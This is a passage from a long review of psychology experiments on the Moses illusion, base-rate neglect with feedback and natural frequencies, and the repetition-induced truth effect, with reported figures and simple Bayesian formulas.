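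The 25% is more striking because the correct response appeared on the screen after every question, so people who had just missed a wrong name saw "can't say" before the next question. The errors continued despite dozens of such corrections, though the averages don't show how much anyone improved.

People could look straight at a capitalised wrong name and still accept it, so Kamas and colleagues concluded that people must be matching the features that make up a word's meaning rather than whole words. They tested this by asking another question just before the critical one. For example, "What sea did Moses part?" brings to mind something that Moses did and Noah didn't. Büttner reports that the illusion rate was 30% after a question of this kind, 41% after one that stressed what the two men share, and 42% after an irrelevant one. A reminder of how Moses differs from Noah helped about as much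 as capital letters did, even though it didn't mention the Ark or warn anyone.

The features a wrong name shares with the right one needn't be biblical or even very meaningful. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked what famous line Louis Armstrong said when he first set foot on the moon. People accepted the jazz musician as often as they accepted Moses, and they accepted a name even more often when it resembled the right one in both sound and meaning. Shafto and MacKay attribute the Armstrong error to sound. Büttner objects that both Armstrongs were famous Americans and that the surname alone fits the moon landing perfectly, which would make this another partial match.

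### With the right answer on the screen

In most of these experiments, people had to come up with "can't say" themselves, but Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) listed it as an option. In four experiments, each participant answered 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. For the question about the Ark, the options were "two", "three", "can't say" and "don't know". The instructions explained that some questions could not be answered and that "can't say" was the correct answer to those.

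In the first experiment, 98 students chose the illusory answer to 49% of the distorted questions. They chose "can't say" for about eight of the 20 distorted questions and two of the 20 sound ones, so they had understood what that option was for. In the second experiment, with 200 people online, the option read "This question can't be answered in this form", in case people had taken "can't say" to mean "I don't know". The illusion rate was 52.6%. Shuffling the options for each question made no significant difference, so people weren't just clicking on the first one.

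The online participants then answered plain versions of all 40 questions, such as which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark, and got 73% right. Excluding the questions whose plain version a person got wrong lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the error. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) point out in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that this test is imperfect, because people are tired by then and because reading a distorted question can impair later memory of the right fact. Both problems would make people look more ignorant than they were when they made the error.

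In the other two experiments, students gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one, while a third group received only a flat fee. Answering "don't know" cost nothing. At the higher rate, a student could earn up to €12 on top of the fee. In one experiment, with 315 students, illusory answers fell slightly as the stakes rose. In the other, with 298 students, the difference was not significant, with an average of 7.5 illusory answers out of 20 at the highest stakes and 8.2 with no stakes.

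When Speckmann and Unkelbach pooled the two groups, the effect of money was statistically reliable but tiny: they paid about €4 for each illusory answer it prevented. The number of correct answers did not rise. People with money at stake chose "don't know" more often, which was a sensible way to avoid a loss but doesn't show that they had noticed the wrong name. Larger sums might do more, but these students had a reason to read carefully, since they stood to lose 30 cents on every mistake, and they still accepted more than a third of the wrong names.

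### Doubt without detection

Park and Reder's account of partial matching suggests that noticing the wrong name takes a slow second look. Beucler and colleagues tested this with the two-response method, using 20 of Speckmann and Unkelbach's questions that most people could answer. Participants had five seconds to give their first answer.

Among 100 Americans, 20.4% of first answers and 35.9% of final answers to distorted questions were correct, compared with 89.1% and 92% for sound questions. A second look helped, but on average 46% of a person's correct final answers had already been correct under the deadline. In a second experiment with another 100 people, which cut the deadline to four seconds and made the memory task harder, that share fell to 28%. The drop suggests that some of the quick detections in the first experiment involved a little deliberation, though people still made some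 detections under the tighter limits.

People who answered a distorted question wrongly usually did so again when it was repeated with unlimited time. In the first experiment, they were wrong both times on 63% of the distorted questions and corrected a wrong first answer on only 17%, so 79% of wrong first answers stayed wrong. In the second experiment, 74% did.

Beucler and colleagues contrast wrong-name questions with the bat-and-ball problem, where a person can learn one method and apply it to any prices, as the successful learners in Raoelison and De Neys's experiment seem to have done. No such method exists for wrong names. Noticing that Snow White wasn't at the ball takes different knowledge from noticing that Moses wasn't on the Ark, so catching one error does little to help a person catch the other.

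People who missed the wrong name were less sure of their answers. In the first experiment, their average confidence in wrong first answers to distorted questions was 72%, compared with 90% for correct answers to sound questions. In the second, it was 71% compared with 87%. Beucler and colleagues infer that many people who say "two" have also brought Noah to mind in some form, and that competition between the two responses lowers their confidence. This resembles Sloman's simultaneous contradictory belief but is a weaker claim, because a person can feel less certain without believing anything about Noah at that moment.

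The doubt was modest, since confidence of 72% is still far above the 40% that people reported when they got a sound question wrong. Some of the gap may also reflect shaky knowledge, because a person who only half remembers the story of the Ark will be both less confident and less likely to notice Moses. Most importantly, confidence dropped mainly for answers that people later corrected. The drop was much smaller where they stayed wrong, and in the first experiment it was no longer significant once the researchers left out "don't know" answers. Low confidence might help an auditor find some errors, but it would be least useful for finding the ones that persist.

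The third experiment varied how similar the wrong name was to the right one. About half of the 200 participants saw strong impostors such as Moses, and the rest saw weak ones such as Goliath, which other people had rated less similar to the right name. Everyone answered one set of questions under the deadline and memory load, and a different set with as much time as they liked.

| | Strong impostor (e.g. Moses) | Weak impostor (e.g. Goliath) |
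|---|---|---|
| Distorted questions answered correctly, under the deadline | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Distorted questions answered correctly, with unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Confidence in wrong quick answers to distorted questions | 74.3% | 73.4% |
| Confidence in correct quick answers to distorted questions | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Confidence in correct quick answers to sound questions | 89.2% | 88.8% |

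The weak impostors roughly doubled correct answers under the deadline, as partial matching predicts. Beucler and colleagues had expected people to feel more conflict, and so more doubt, when they accepted Goliath than when they accepted Moses, because Goliath should bring Noah to mind more strongly. But people were just as confident. Even with unlimited time and instructions to think as deeply as possible, they failed to give the right response to more than half of the questions with weak impostors.

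### The price of suspicion

A person could avoid every Moses illusion by answering "can't say" to every question, so a remedy must also be judged by its effect on sound questions. Song and Schwarz gave 32 students a sound question, about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives, and then the question about Moses. Half the students read the questions in plain black type and half in a hard-to-read grey script.

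When the question was in plain type, 15 of 17 students said that Moses took two animals of each kind, compared with 8 of 15 when it was in the grey script. The script also lowered correct answers to the question without a wrong name, whose answer was Switzerland, from 15 of 17 to 8 of 15. Song and Schwarz suggest that text that is hard to read feels unfamiliar, so people trust their first thought less, whether it is "two" or "Switzerland". They argue that closer attention alone wouldn't explain the result, because it should not make people worse at naming Switzerland.

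Taken at face value, these figures show little reason to use the hard-to-read type. Correct responses to the Moses question rose from 6% to 40%, but correct answers about Switzerland fell from 88% to 53%, so overall accuracy would not improve on a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question. If only one question in ten were distorted, overall accuracy would fall from about 80% to 52%.

The figures are too weak to rely on. Each group had only about 16 students, and each student answered a single distorted question. A second experiment with 60 students used a question about what swallowed Joshua (the man swallowed was Jonah). Illusory answers fell from 47% to 23%, but neither the rise in "can't say" answers nor the fall in correct answers about Switzerland was statistically significant. Song and Schwarz got clearer results only by combining the two experiments. They also cited early findings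 by Alter and colleagues on hard-to-read type and reasoning as consistent with their explanation, but those findings later failed to hold up. The findings concerned different problems, so their failure doesn't refute the Moses result, but it is a good reason to want a much larger test.

The experiments with capital letters give better evidence about the loss of accuracy on sound questions, and the loss is smaller. In the first, capitals raised correct responses to distorted questions from 48% to 62% and lowered correct answers to sound questions from 80% to 74%. At those rates, capitals improve overall accuracy only if more than three in ten questions are distorted. In the second, which counted only questions whose facts people knew, correct responses to distorted questions rose from 53% to 66%, and accuracy on sound questions stayed at 77%. Directing people's suspicion to one word seems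 to do less harm than making them suspicious in general. But Kamas and colleagues could do this because they had written the questions and knew which word to capitalise.

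## When does base-rate neglect survive feedback, and when does it disappear?

Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody who knows where an error lies, but events can still provide evidence of it. For example, a doctor who trusts a test too much may later learn which of the patients who tested positive were really ill. Base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore or underweight how common something is when judging a particular case, is a good error for studying whether people use such evidence.

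Suppose that 15% of people have a disease, and that a test for it comes out positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Someone who tests positive has a 41% chance of being ill, but many people say the chance is 80%.

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Let S stand for being ill and + for a positive test, so that P(S | +) is the probability that a person who tests positive is ill. Then:

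P(S | +) = P(+ | S) × P(S) ÷ P(+)

The share of all people who are ill and test positive is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12, and the share who are healthy and test positive is 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17. The probability that someone who tests positive is ill is therefore 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%.

The same calculation is easier when it is stated as counts of people. Of every 100 people, 15 are ill, and 12 of those test positive. Of the 85 who are healthy, 17 also test positive. So 12 of the 29 people who test positive are ill.

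The lure, 80%, would be correct if half of all people had the disease. An ill person is four times as likely as a healthy person to test positive, so if the two groups were the same size, four out of five positive tests would come from ill people. Here the healthy outnumber the ill by 85 to 15, so most positive tests come from healthy people. Because 80% is also the share of ill people who test positive, people may be answering that easier question instead, as Kahneman and Frederick describe.

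### Two hundred rounds of evidence

In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave people the chance to learn from outcomes that the answer of 80% is wrong. They kept the percentages but told a more neutral story. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes and 85 were failures, and a test of a project was right 80% of the time. In each of 200 rounds, a computer drew a project at random. Participants stated how likely the project was to be a success if its test was positive, and how likely if it was negative. Then they saw the test result and whether the project was a success. In the second hundred rounds, they stated their beliefs only every tenth round but still saw every outcome. The screen listed the results of all earlier rounds. Participants could win $25, and they had the best chance of winning if they gave their honest best estimates.

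Sixty-four students, the informed group, knew both the 15% and the 80%. Another 64, the uninformed group, did the same task without either number, so their final answers show how much students could learn from the outcomes alone.

In the first round, 56% of the informed group answered 80% after a positive test and 20% after a negative one, which are the answers that ignore the base rate. Fewer than 5% gave the correct answers. The group's average belief after a positive test fell from 64% to 53% by round 100 and was 54% in round 200. The uninformed group began with guesses averaging 60% and reached 46%. The informed group therefore ended further from the correct answer than the uninformed group, even though it had everything it needed to work out the answer at the start.

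The average of 54% combines two different groups of people. By the last round, 34% of the informed group were within 10 percentage points of the answers that ignore the base rate, and 36% were within 10 points of the frequencies they had seen. Thirteen per cent gave exactly 80% and 20% in both the first and last rounds. Among those who started with 80% and 20%, the average final belief after a positive test was 15 points higher than in the uninformed group. The rest of the informed group, only 28 people, finished level with the uninformed group.

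The outcomes were clearly inconsistent with 80%. In 200 rounds, a participant saw about 59 projects with positive tests, and about 24 of them succeeded. If 80% had been right, about 47 would have succeeded. But no single round could show this, because a failure after a positive test is unsurprising whether the true figure is 41% or 80%. A participant had to go back through the list and count to notice the discrepancy.

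### Confidence and attention

Esponda and colleagues suspected that the informed group did not count because they saw no reason to. To test this, they repeated the experiment with another 70 students who knew both numbers, but showed them a message after the first round. Ninety per cent of these students read that both of their answers were "NOT CORRECT". The message appeared only once and did not include what was wrong with the answers or whether they were too high or too low. After 200 rounds, the average belief after a positive test was 43%. Students who had started at 80% reached 45% and the others reached 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidently, people who hold on to 80% can learn from outcomes as well as others can once they have a reason to pay attention to them.

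Telling people that their answer was wrong helped much less on the bat-and-ball problem. The most likely reason is that students in this experiment who gave up the answer of 80% could read the correct one off a list of outcomes. People who give up the answer of 10 cents on the bat-and-ball problem still have to do the algebra.

Two further versions measured how much feedback people wanted. Participants could lock in their answers at any point, and the computer then used those answers for all remaining rounds. This saved them clicking but did not let them leave early. Only half of those who knew the numbers chose to see more than 20 rounds of outcomes, and 4% saw all 200. Of those who didn't know the numbers, 94% saw more than 20 rounds and 31% saw all 200.

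People can lock in early without being overconfident. Those who knew the numbers and did not start at 80% locked in at least as early as those who did, but ended up about as accurate as people who had not been given the numbers. They may have needed fewer rounds because they could combine the outcomes with the numbers. Stopping early hurt those who started at 80%. Twelve of them (39%) locked in at round 61 on average and kept 80% and 20% for all 200 rounds.

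The informed students also remembered the outcomes differently. In *Online Appendix for Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel report that after round 200 they asked participants how many times each combination of test result and outcome had occurred, with $25 at stake for a good answer. Successes had followed 41% of positive tests. The uninformed group's recollections implied 47%, and those of the informed students who had started at 80% implied 54%. These students' stated beliefs matched their recollections about as well as other participants' did, so part of their error came from misremembering the evidence. They may have reconstructed it from what they expected to see.

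If people struggle to collect the evidence, collecting it for them should help. In another pair of versions, with 59 students each, the screen showed a running table of how often each test result had occurred with each outcome, and the percentage of successes after positive and after negative tests. Students had to type in these figures every 20 rounds, so they can't have overlooked them. The average belief after a positive test reached 44% among students who knew the numbers and 41% among those who didn't. But 8% of the students who knew the numbers still gave 80% and 20% in both the first round and the last, with the true frequencies on the screen.

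Esponda and colleagues attribute these results to what they call an incorrect mental model, which leaves out or misrepresents something important about a situation and makes people confident in the answer they reach. Someone who believes the answer depends only on the test's accuracy doesn't feel that anything is missing. This confidence hinders learning because people take in less evidence and give less weight to what they do take in.

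A simple formula separates the two effects. Let b be a person's first belief and f the frequency of success in the n positive tests that the person has seen. Let η stand for confidence, counted as the number of outcomes that the first belief is worth, and σ for attention, the share of outcomes that the person effectively takes in. The later belief is then an average of b and f, weighted by η and σn:

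later belief = (η × b + σn × f) ÷ (η + σn)

Esponda and colleagues assumed that people who saw the running table took in everything (σ = 1), and used their answers to estimate confidence (η). For beliefs after a positive test, they estimated η at 4.2 for people who knew the numbers and 2.2 for people who didn't. Applying these values to the original groups, they estimated attention (σ) at 0.10 for the informed group and 0.18 for the uninformed. With 59 positive tests, these estimates imply final beliefs of about 51% and 45%, slightly below the 54% and 46% observed. If the informed group had been as attentive as the uninformed but no less confident, they would have reached about 48%, halfway between the two estimates. The researchers therefore judge higher confidence and lower attention equally important in explaining the gap. This split depends on the assumption of full attention to the table,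 which is doubtful because 8% of people ignored it. It also assumes that people learn gradually. Some did, but others held their first answer for a long time and then changed it abruptly.

### A new problem, and a vote

A person can move from 80% to 41% by copying the frequency on the screen, without understanding why 80% was wrong. To test for understanding, Esponda and colleagues ended with a new problem, in which 95% of projects were successes and the test was 85% accurate. This time both of the original groups knew the numbers, and they answered once, without feedback. The correct answer is 99% after a positive test and still 77% after a negative one, because successes are so common.

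When the numbers changed, 47% of the formerly uninformed students, who had never had a base rate to neglect, gave answers within 5 points of those that ignore it, compared with 25% of the informed students. Some of the informed students had therefore learned something general, but they hadn't learned the rule, because their average answers were 85% and 41%. They had also had more help than the 200 rounds, since both groups had seen tables of their results before the numbers changed. Those tables had brought nearly everyone close to the correct answers to the first problem.

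The mental-model account should also hold for other errors people make confidently, so Esponda and colleagues tested it on a voting problem. A participant and a computer each vote for one of two options. Option 1 pays $6. Option 2 pays $10 if a random number between 1 and 100 is above 60, and nothing otherwise. Option 2 takes effect only if both vote for it, and the participant knows that the computer votes for it only when the number is above 60.

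A vote for Option 2 is never worse than a vote for Option 1. Whenever Option 2 would pay nothing, the computer votes for Option 1 and the participant gets $6. A vote for Option 2 therefore brings $10 in 40% of cases and $6 in the rest. To see this, people have to realise that their vote for Option 2 matters only when the computer has also voted for it. Otherwise, the choice looks like one between a safe $6 and a gamble, and someone who dislikes risk will vote for Option 1.

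About a third of the 130 people who played this version online voted for Option 2 the first time. They then played 99 more rounds, and between rounds they saw what someone who had voted for one option or the other had earned. By the end, 57% voted for Option 2. Another 130 people played without knowing the amounts or how the computer voted, and 75% of them were voting for Option 2 by the end. The difference was larger among people whose first vote was for Option 1: 43% of those who knew the details ended up voting for Option 2, compared with 70% of those who didn't. As expected, people who knew the details had been more confident in their first vote (3.8 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale).

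Esponda and colleagues then described the same options in a deliberately convoluted way that hid the contrast between a safe choice and a gamble. Average confidence among people who knew the details fell to 3.4. In the last round, 70% of them voted for Option 2, the better answer. That was more than with the clearer description, and about as many as among people who didn't know the details.

Confidence fell modestly, and the convoluted wording may have helped in some other way, for instance by never suggesting a gamble. The result is not new evidence that hard-to-read type helps, because these participants could learn from 99 rounds of outcomes. On the account given here, the confusing description only made them more willing to use those outcomes.

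The account also fits some of the findings on the other errors. Many people who answer 10 cents are sure enough to bet on it. With the Moses illusion, confidence fell mainly for the wrong answers that people later corrected. Esponda and colleagues expect people to correct their errors more readily when they know they are taking a shortcut, and to keep making them when they don't suspect that anything is missing. They name the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show, as a likely example of an error that lasts.

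### The same numbers as counts

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that errors like base-rate neglect have more to do with the questions than with the people who answer them. Gigerenzer (1991) claimed that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. Part of the argument is philosophical. Some statisticians hold that a probability is a long-run frequency, so it makes no sense to speak of the probability that one particular patient is ill, and an answer to a meaningless question can't be an error. This objection doesn't apply to the 80% in the experiment with projects, because the computer drew a new project in every round and 41% was the long-run frequency of success.

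The other part is a psychological claim, that people reason well when information comes in the form they would meet in life. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage developed it in 1995. A doctor in a society without writing would learn by seeing patients one at a time, not by reading that a test is 80% accurate. The doctor would remember how many patients had both a certain symptom and the disease, and how many had the symptom without the disease. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage call these counts natural frequencies. With them, Bayes' rule takes only one addition and one division, as in 12 / (12 + 17). The base rate needs no separate step because the counts already include it. In this example, only 12 of the people who test positive are ill because only 15 people in 100 are ill to begin with.

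Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, recount Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's analogy of a calculator built for Arabic numerals. It fails when someone enters Roman numerals, but that doesn't show that it can't multiply. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought minds had likewise evolved to work on counts of events, and that percentages, a recent invention, were the wrong input.

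Some counts leave out the base rate. For example, 80 of every 100 ill people test positive, and so do 20 of every 100 healthy people. These counts start from equal numbers of ill and healthy people, so adding them up in the natural way gives 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%, which is the lure.

When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave people problems of this sort, 16% of answers were correct with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer later cited results from 160 gynaecologists in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015). Given percentages, 21% could work out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram was to have breast cancer, and 87% could after training in turning percentages into natural frequencies.

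Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer was refuting a position they had never held. They had written years earlier that the same problem can be easy in one form and hard in another, and they had discovered that asking for counts instead of percentages reduces a related error. In a question about a health survey of 100 men, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack, which is impossible. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked for the number of men, and to 11% when the order of the two questions was also reversed.

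Kahneman and Tversky also disputed Gigerenzer's 1991 claim that "If one lets the subjects do the random drawing base-rate neglect disappears". They cited several experiments in which people drew the samples themselves, for example numbered balls from a bingo cage, and still gave the base rate too little weight. In Gigerenzer's own experiment, the answers to all six informative descriptions missed the correct figure in the direction of neglect, by between 6.6 and 15.5 points. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally underweight base rates they have read, but don't ignore them.

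Learning from cases did not always help either. Gluck and Bower (1988) had people diagnose 250 imaginary patients, each with some pattern of four symptoms. After each guess, people learned whether the patient had a common disease or one that was a third as frequent. At the end they estimated how often each single symptom went with the rare disease, and they answered as though the two diseases were equally common. This seems to conflict with the doctor who learns by counting, and with the uninformed group in the experiment with projects, who learned the frequencies fairly well. But that group had only one test to follow and a written record, while Gluck and Bower's participants had to work out the frequency for one symptom from cases that combined four. People seem to track frequencies well when the cases are simple enough to tally.

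Kahneman and Tversky argued instead that counts help because they make it easier to see that one group lies inside another. If so, the benefit should vanish when people can't compare the groups. They asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. Of the students who answered both questions, 64% estimated no more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Among students who saw only one of the questions, the typical estimate was between 13 and 20 for bank tellers and more than 50 for feminist bank tellers. Both groups gave counts, so counts alone did not remove the error.

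Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, answered that Kahneman and Tversky had misdescribed the claim, which was never simply that counts make all cognitive illusions disappear. He also objected that their heuristics were too vague to be tested. Tversky died that year, but the dispute continued. Gigerenzer (2018), in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, still rejected the view that biases are as persistent as visual illusions. Kahneman and Tversky had already argued that visual illusions are not so persistent either. The Müller-Lyer illusion disappears when both figures sit inside a rectangular frame, yet nobody concludes that it was never an illusion.

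### Why most people still fail with counts

Later research supports Gigerenzer's claim that counts help, but not the stronger claim that the errors disappear. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) combined the results of 35 studies and found that 4% of people solved such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies, which still leaves 76% wrong. The share who neglect the base rate must be lower than 76%, because these studies usually count every wrong answer as a failure, and errors of neglect are less common with counts.

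Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined how unsuccessful solvers approached the problems. They gave 180 students at the University of Regensburg, most of whom were training to teach mathematics, one problem in percentages and one in counts, and asked them to write out their calculations. One of the problems asked what proportion of people with fresh needle pricks are addicted to heroin. Ten people in 100,000 are addicted, and all ten have fresh needle pricks, as do 190 of the 99,990 who are not addicted. The answer is 10 out of 200, or 5%.

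The students' success depended much more on the form in which they calculated than on the form in which they read the problem. In 49% of the problems that came in counts, they turned the counts into probabilities and tried to apply the full version of Bayes' rule. Only 9% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 61% when they kept the counts. Students translated percentages into counts in only 18% of the problems that came in percentages, but 53% of those answers were correct, compared with 13% when they kept the percentages.

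The students chose how to calculate, but Weber and colleagues have some evidence that the better ones weren't more likely to choose counts. The 42 students preparing to teach at the academic type of secondary school solved 50% of the problems and the others 21%, yet the two groups used counts about equally often. Weber and colleagues attribute the choice not to use counts to the Einstellung effect, which Meyer and Frederick also invoke for the bat-and-ball problem. German schools teach probability mainly with fractions and percentages, so students have years of practice with these, and some may think that counts aren't proper mathematics.

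This can't be the whole explanation, because students who received counts and used them still got 39% of the answers wrong. The benefit also varied with the story. Counts raised correct answers from 22% to 51% on the problem about heroin, but only from 19% to 22% on one about drunk drivers and accidents. Johnson and Tubau (2015), in *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving*, point to another obstacle, citing evidence that success drops sharply as soon as a problem needs more than one arithmetical step, even when every step is trivial.

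Pictures help about as much as counts do. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the same meta-analysis found that a visual aid raised correct answers from 4% to 26% when the numbers were percentages, and from 24% to 47% when they were counts. The gain with percentages would be surprising if people could reason well only with counts. In experiments by Miroslav Sirota and colleagues, icons that looked more like real people worked no better than abstract ones. Diagrams helped when they clarified which groups were part of others. This favours Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, though Gigerenzer and Hoffrage reply that their theory included the relation between the groups from the start.

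For some questions, counts are even a worse format than probabilities. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to judge the probability that a woman both had breast cancer and tested positive. In three of the five layouts tested, people did better with probabilities because the layout already showed the one they needed, whereas with counts they still had to find and combine two numbers. A format seems to help to the extent that it leaves people less to calculate, and what they need to calculate depends on the question.

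Fenwick and colleagues put accuracy with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task, close to what Gigerenzer and Hoffrage found three decades earlier. Fenwick's group argues that researchers have spent too long asking which format works best and should study how some people succeed with percentages.

### One table against two hundred rounds

In the experiment with projects, Esponda and colleagues compared the effects of experience and a change of format on the same people. Over 200 rounds, the informed group's average belief after a positive test fell by 10 points. The researchers then showed them the results of those same rounds in a table with four cells, one for each combination of test result and outcome. The average fell by about another 14 points, to the correct answer. The students had already seen all the information in the table, and the list of outcomes had been on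 the screen throughout.

The students' average of close to 41% doesn't show that counts are a stronger remedy than the 4% to 24% in the meta-analysis suggests. The table reported what had happened to actual projects, so a student could find the answer by dividing one cell by the sum of two. The average could also be close to 41% without every student answering 41%, whereas the meta-analysis counted exact solutions.

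The effective changes also require different knowledge. Only someone who knows the right answer, or at least knows that the first one is wrong, can send the message that brought the average to 43%. The table requires many similar cases with known outcomes. Rewriting percentages as natural frequencies requires neither, so it is the easiest of the three for an auditor to use, but it is also the one that leaves most people with the wrong answer.

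## Can showing a claim again make the error worse?

Showing people the bat-and-ball problem fifty times in different words did not change how most of them answered. But repetition causes the truth effect, in which people judge a statement they have seen before to be truer than one they haven't, so showing a claim again can make the error worse. An auditor who shows a rater the same claim several times may therefore make the rater more likely to accept it.

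The usual explanation is that people take ease of processing as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains why this is partly sensible. A coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease carries some information. But repetition also makes a claim easier to process, and people notice the feeling of ease more than its source. Ease can have the same effect without repetition. In an experiment by Reber and Schwarz that Calio, Musch and Nadarevic describe, people were more likely to call a statement true when its colour contrast made it easier to read.

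Outside the laboratory, trusting a claim more when it is repeated often serves people well. Speckmann (2022), in *Investigating Meaningful Consequences as an Attenuation Strategy for the Truth Effect*, gives the example of someone who hears from a friend, then a colleague, then a television quiz that Freddie Mercury was born in Zanzibar. It is reasonable to become more confident each time, because most of what people hear is true, as this claim is. But repetition also makes false statements seem more believable.

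### A second and a half per statement

Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 1977, in three sessions two weeks apart. Each session had 60 statements, 20 of which were repeated in every session, and participants rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones. Most researchers now use a single session with an exposure phase and a judgment phase.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, ran a typical version with 321 people. In the exposure phase, participants read 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, including false ones such as "Adelaide is Australia's oldest city". In the judgment phase, they saw those 60 again, mixed with 60 new ones, and marked each statement true or false. Half of the statements in each set were true. Participants called 63.3% of the repeated statements true and 50.7% of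 the new ones. The difference, 12.6 percentage points, is the truth effect. The computer randomly chose which statements to repeat for each person, so the repeated ones weren't simply more plausible. Participants also responded faster to repeated statements (3.8 seconds compared with 4.4), as one would expect if they were easier to process.

When participants rate truth on a scale, researchers subtract the average rating of new statements from that of repeated ones. They divide the difference by the standard deviation of the ratings to get an effect size they can compare across experiments. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after adjusting it downwards because small studies with weak results seemed to be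 missing from the literature. The effect did not differ significantly between true and false statements.

### When people know better

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made statements more believable even when they contradicted facts people knew. Researchers had long assumed that knowledge limits the effect, so that nobody would come to believe the Atlantic is the largest ocean just by reading it twice.

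They also compared two accounts of how knowledge and ease of processing combine. Let K be the probability that a person retrieves the relevant fact, F the probability that ease decides the answer, and G the probability that someone who has to guess says "true". If ease comes first, a person consults memory only when ease has not already settled the matter, and the probability of calling a false statement true is:

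F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

If knowledge comes first, ease matters only when memory fails, and the probability is:

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

Repetition raises F. When a person is certain to retrieve the fact (K = 1), the first formula reduces to F, so repetition still has its full effect. The second formula reduces to zero, so repetition has no effect.

Fazio and her colleagues found that the first account fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. Its revised models allow that people may find it harder to use a fact to reject a false statement than to confirm a true one, and with this change the two accounts fitted seven earlier data sets about equally well. A new experiment with 198 people added plainly implausible statements. The effect of repetition was 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible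 false ones and 0.17 for implausible ones, and only the account that puts knowledge first fitted these results. In a second experiment, 126 students saw a cue before each statement. Helpful cues, such as "Helicopters require fuel while gliders do not", made their answers much more accurate but did not reduce the truth effect. Knowledge limits the effect of repetition, but repetition still makes statements that nearly everyone rejects seem slightly more true.

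Whether people use their knowledge seems to depend on what they are doing when they first see a claim. In *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked some participants to rate how interesting statements were during the exposure phase, as many experimenters do, and others to rate how true they were. In one experiment, 99 students later judged false statements about well-known facts, such as which land animal is fastest, and facts hardly anyone knows, such as Billy the Kid's last name.

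| False statements later called true | First rated for interest | First rated for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact, new statement | 46% | 46% |
| Known fact, repeated statement | 56% | 43% |
| Unknown fact, new statement | 55% | 51% |
| Unknown fact, repeated statement | 67% | 56% |

Students who had rated interest showed the effect even when the statement contradicted a well-known fact. Rating truth first removed the effect for well-known facts but not for obscure ones, presumably because the students had nothing in memory to check the obscure ones against. The difference between the two kinds of fact wasn't statistically reliable in this experiment, which estimated students' knowledge from other people's scores, but it was reliable in the next two, which tested each student's own knowledge.

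### Warnings and money

Warnings seem to work best before people encounter the claims. In *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) told some people at the outset that some statements would be false. The truth effect was more than twice as large without this warning, and the difference was still there three to six days later. A warning given only at the judgment phase had no detectable effect. Many experimenters routinely give the early warning. Speckmann and Unkelbach did, so their 12.6 points may understate how much repetition affects people who expect to be told the truth.

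Ye and colleagues did not find the same pattern across the literature. The effect size was 0.34 in experiments with a warning before exposure and 0.44 in those without, but the difference was not significant after they controlled for other features of the experiments. They suggest that a warning adds little when people are already rating truth. For 162 of the 366 effect sizes, they could not establish whether there had been a warning. Jalbert and colleagues' result is better evidence of what a warning does because they varied the warning directly.

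A stronger kind of warning describes the truth effect itself. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) told participants about the effect and asked them to prevent it, and in one experiment told them to do so by considering whether they had already seen the statement. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) count warnings among the effective remedies. But people who know about the effect and try to resist it still show some of it, which makes it one of the clearer cases of an error that persists despite awareness.

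Telling people which statements are false helps more. Ye and colleagues found that when experimenters gave some indication of this during the exposure phase, people later judged the repeated statements slightly less true than new ones (−0.18). Feedback at the end of the phase had the largest effect (−1.12, from only seven effect sizes), while labels such as "disputed" or "false" left no reliable difference between repeated and new statements. An auditor can use this remedy only when they already know which statements are false, and then they have less need for the rater's opinion.

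Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether paying people for accuracy reduces the truth effect. One group gained 10 cents for each correct judgment and lost 10 for each wrong one, so a perfect score earned €12. A second group played for half as much and a third for nothing. The paid groups took about half a second longer per statement, but the truth effect hardly changed. It was 12.1 points in the paid groups and 13.4 in the unpaid group, a borderline significant difference in an unplanned comparison. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy* (2021) describes another experiment, in which repeated reminders of a $1 bonus made no difference.

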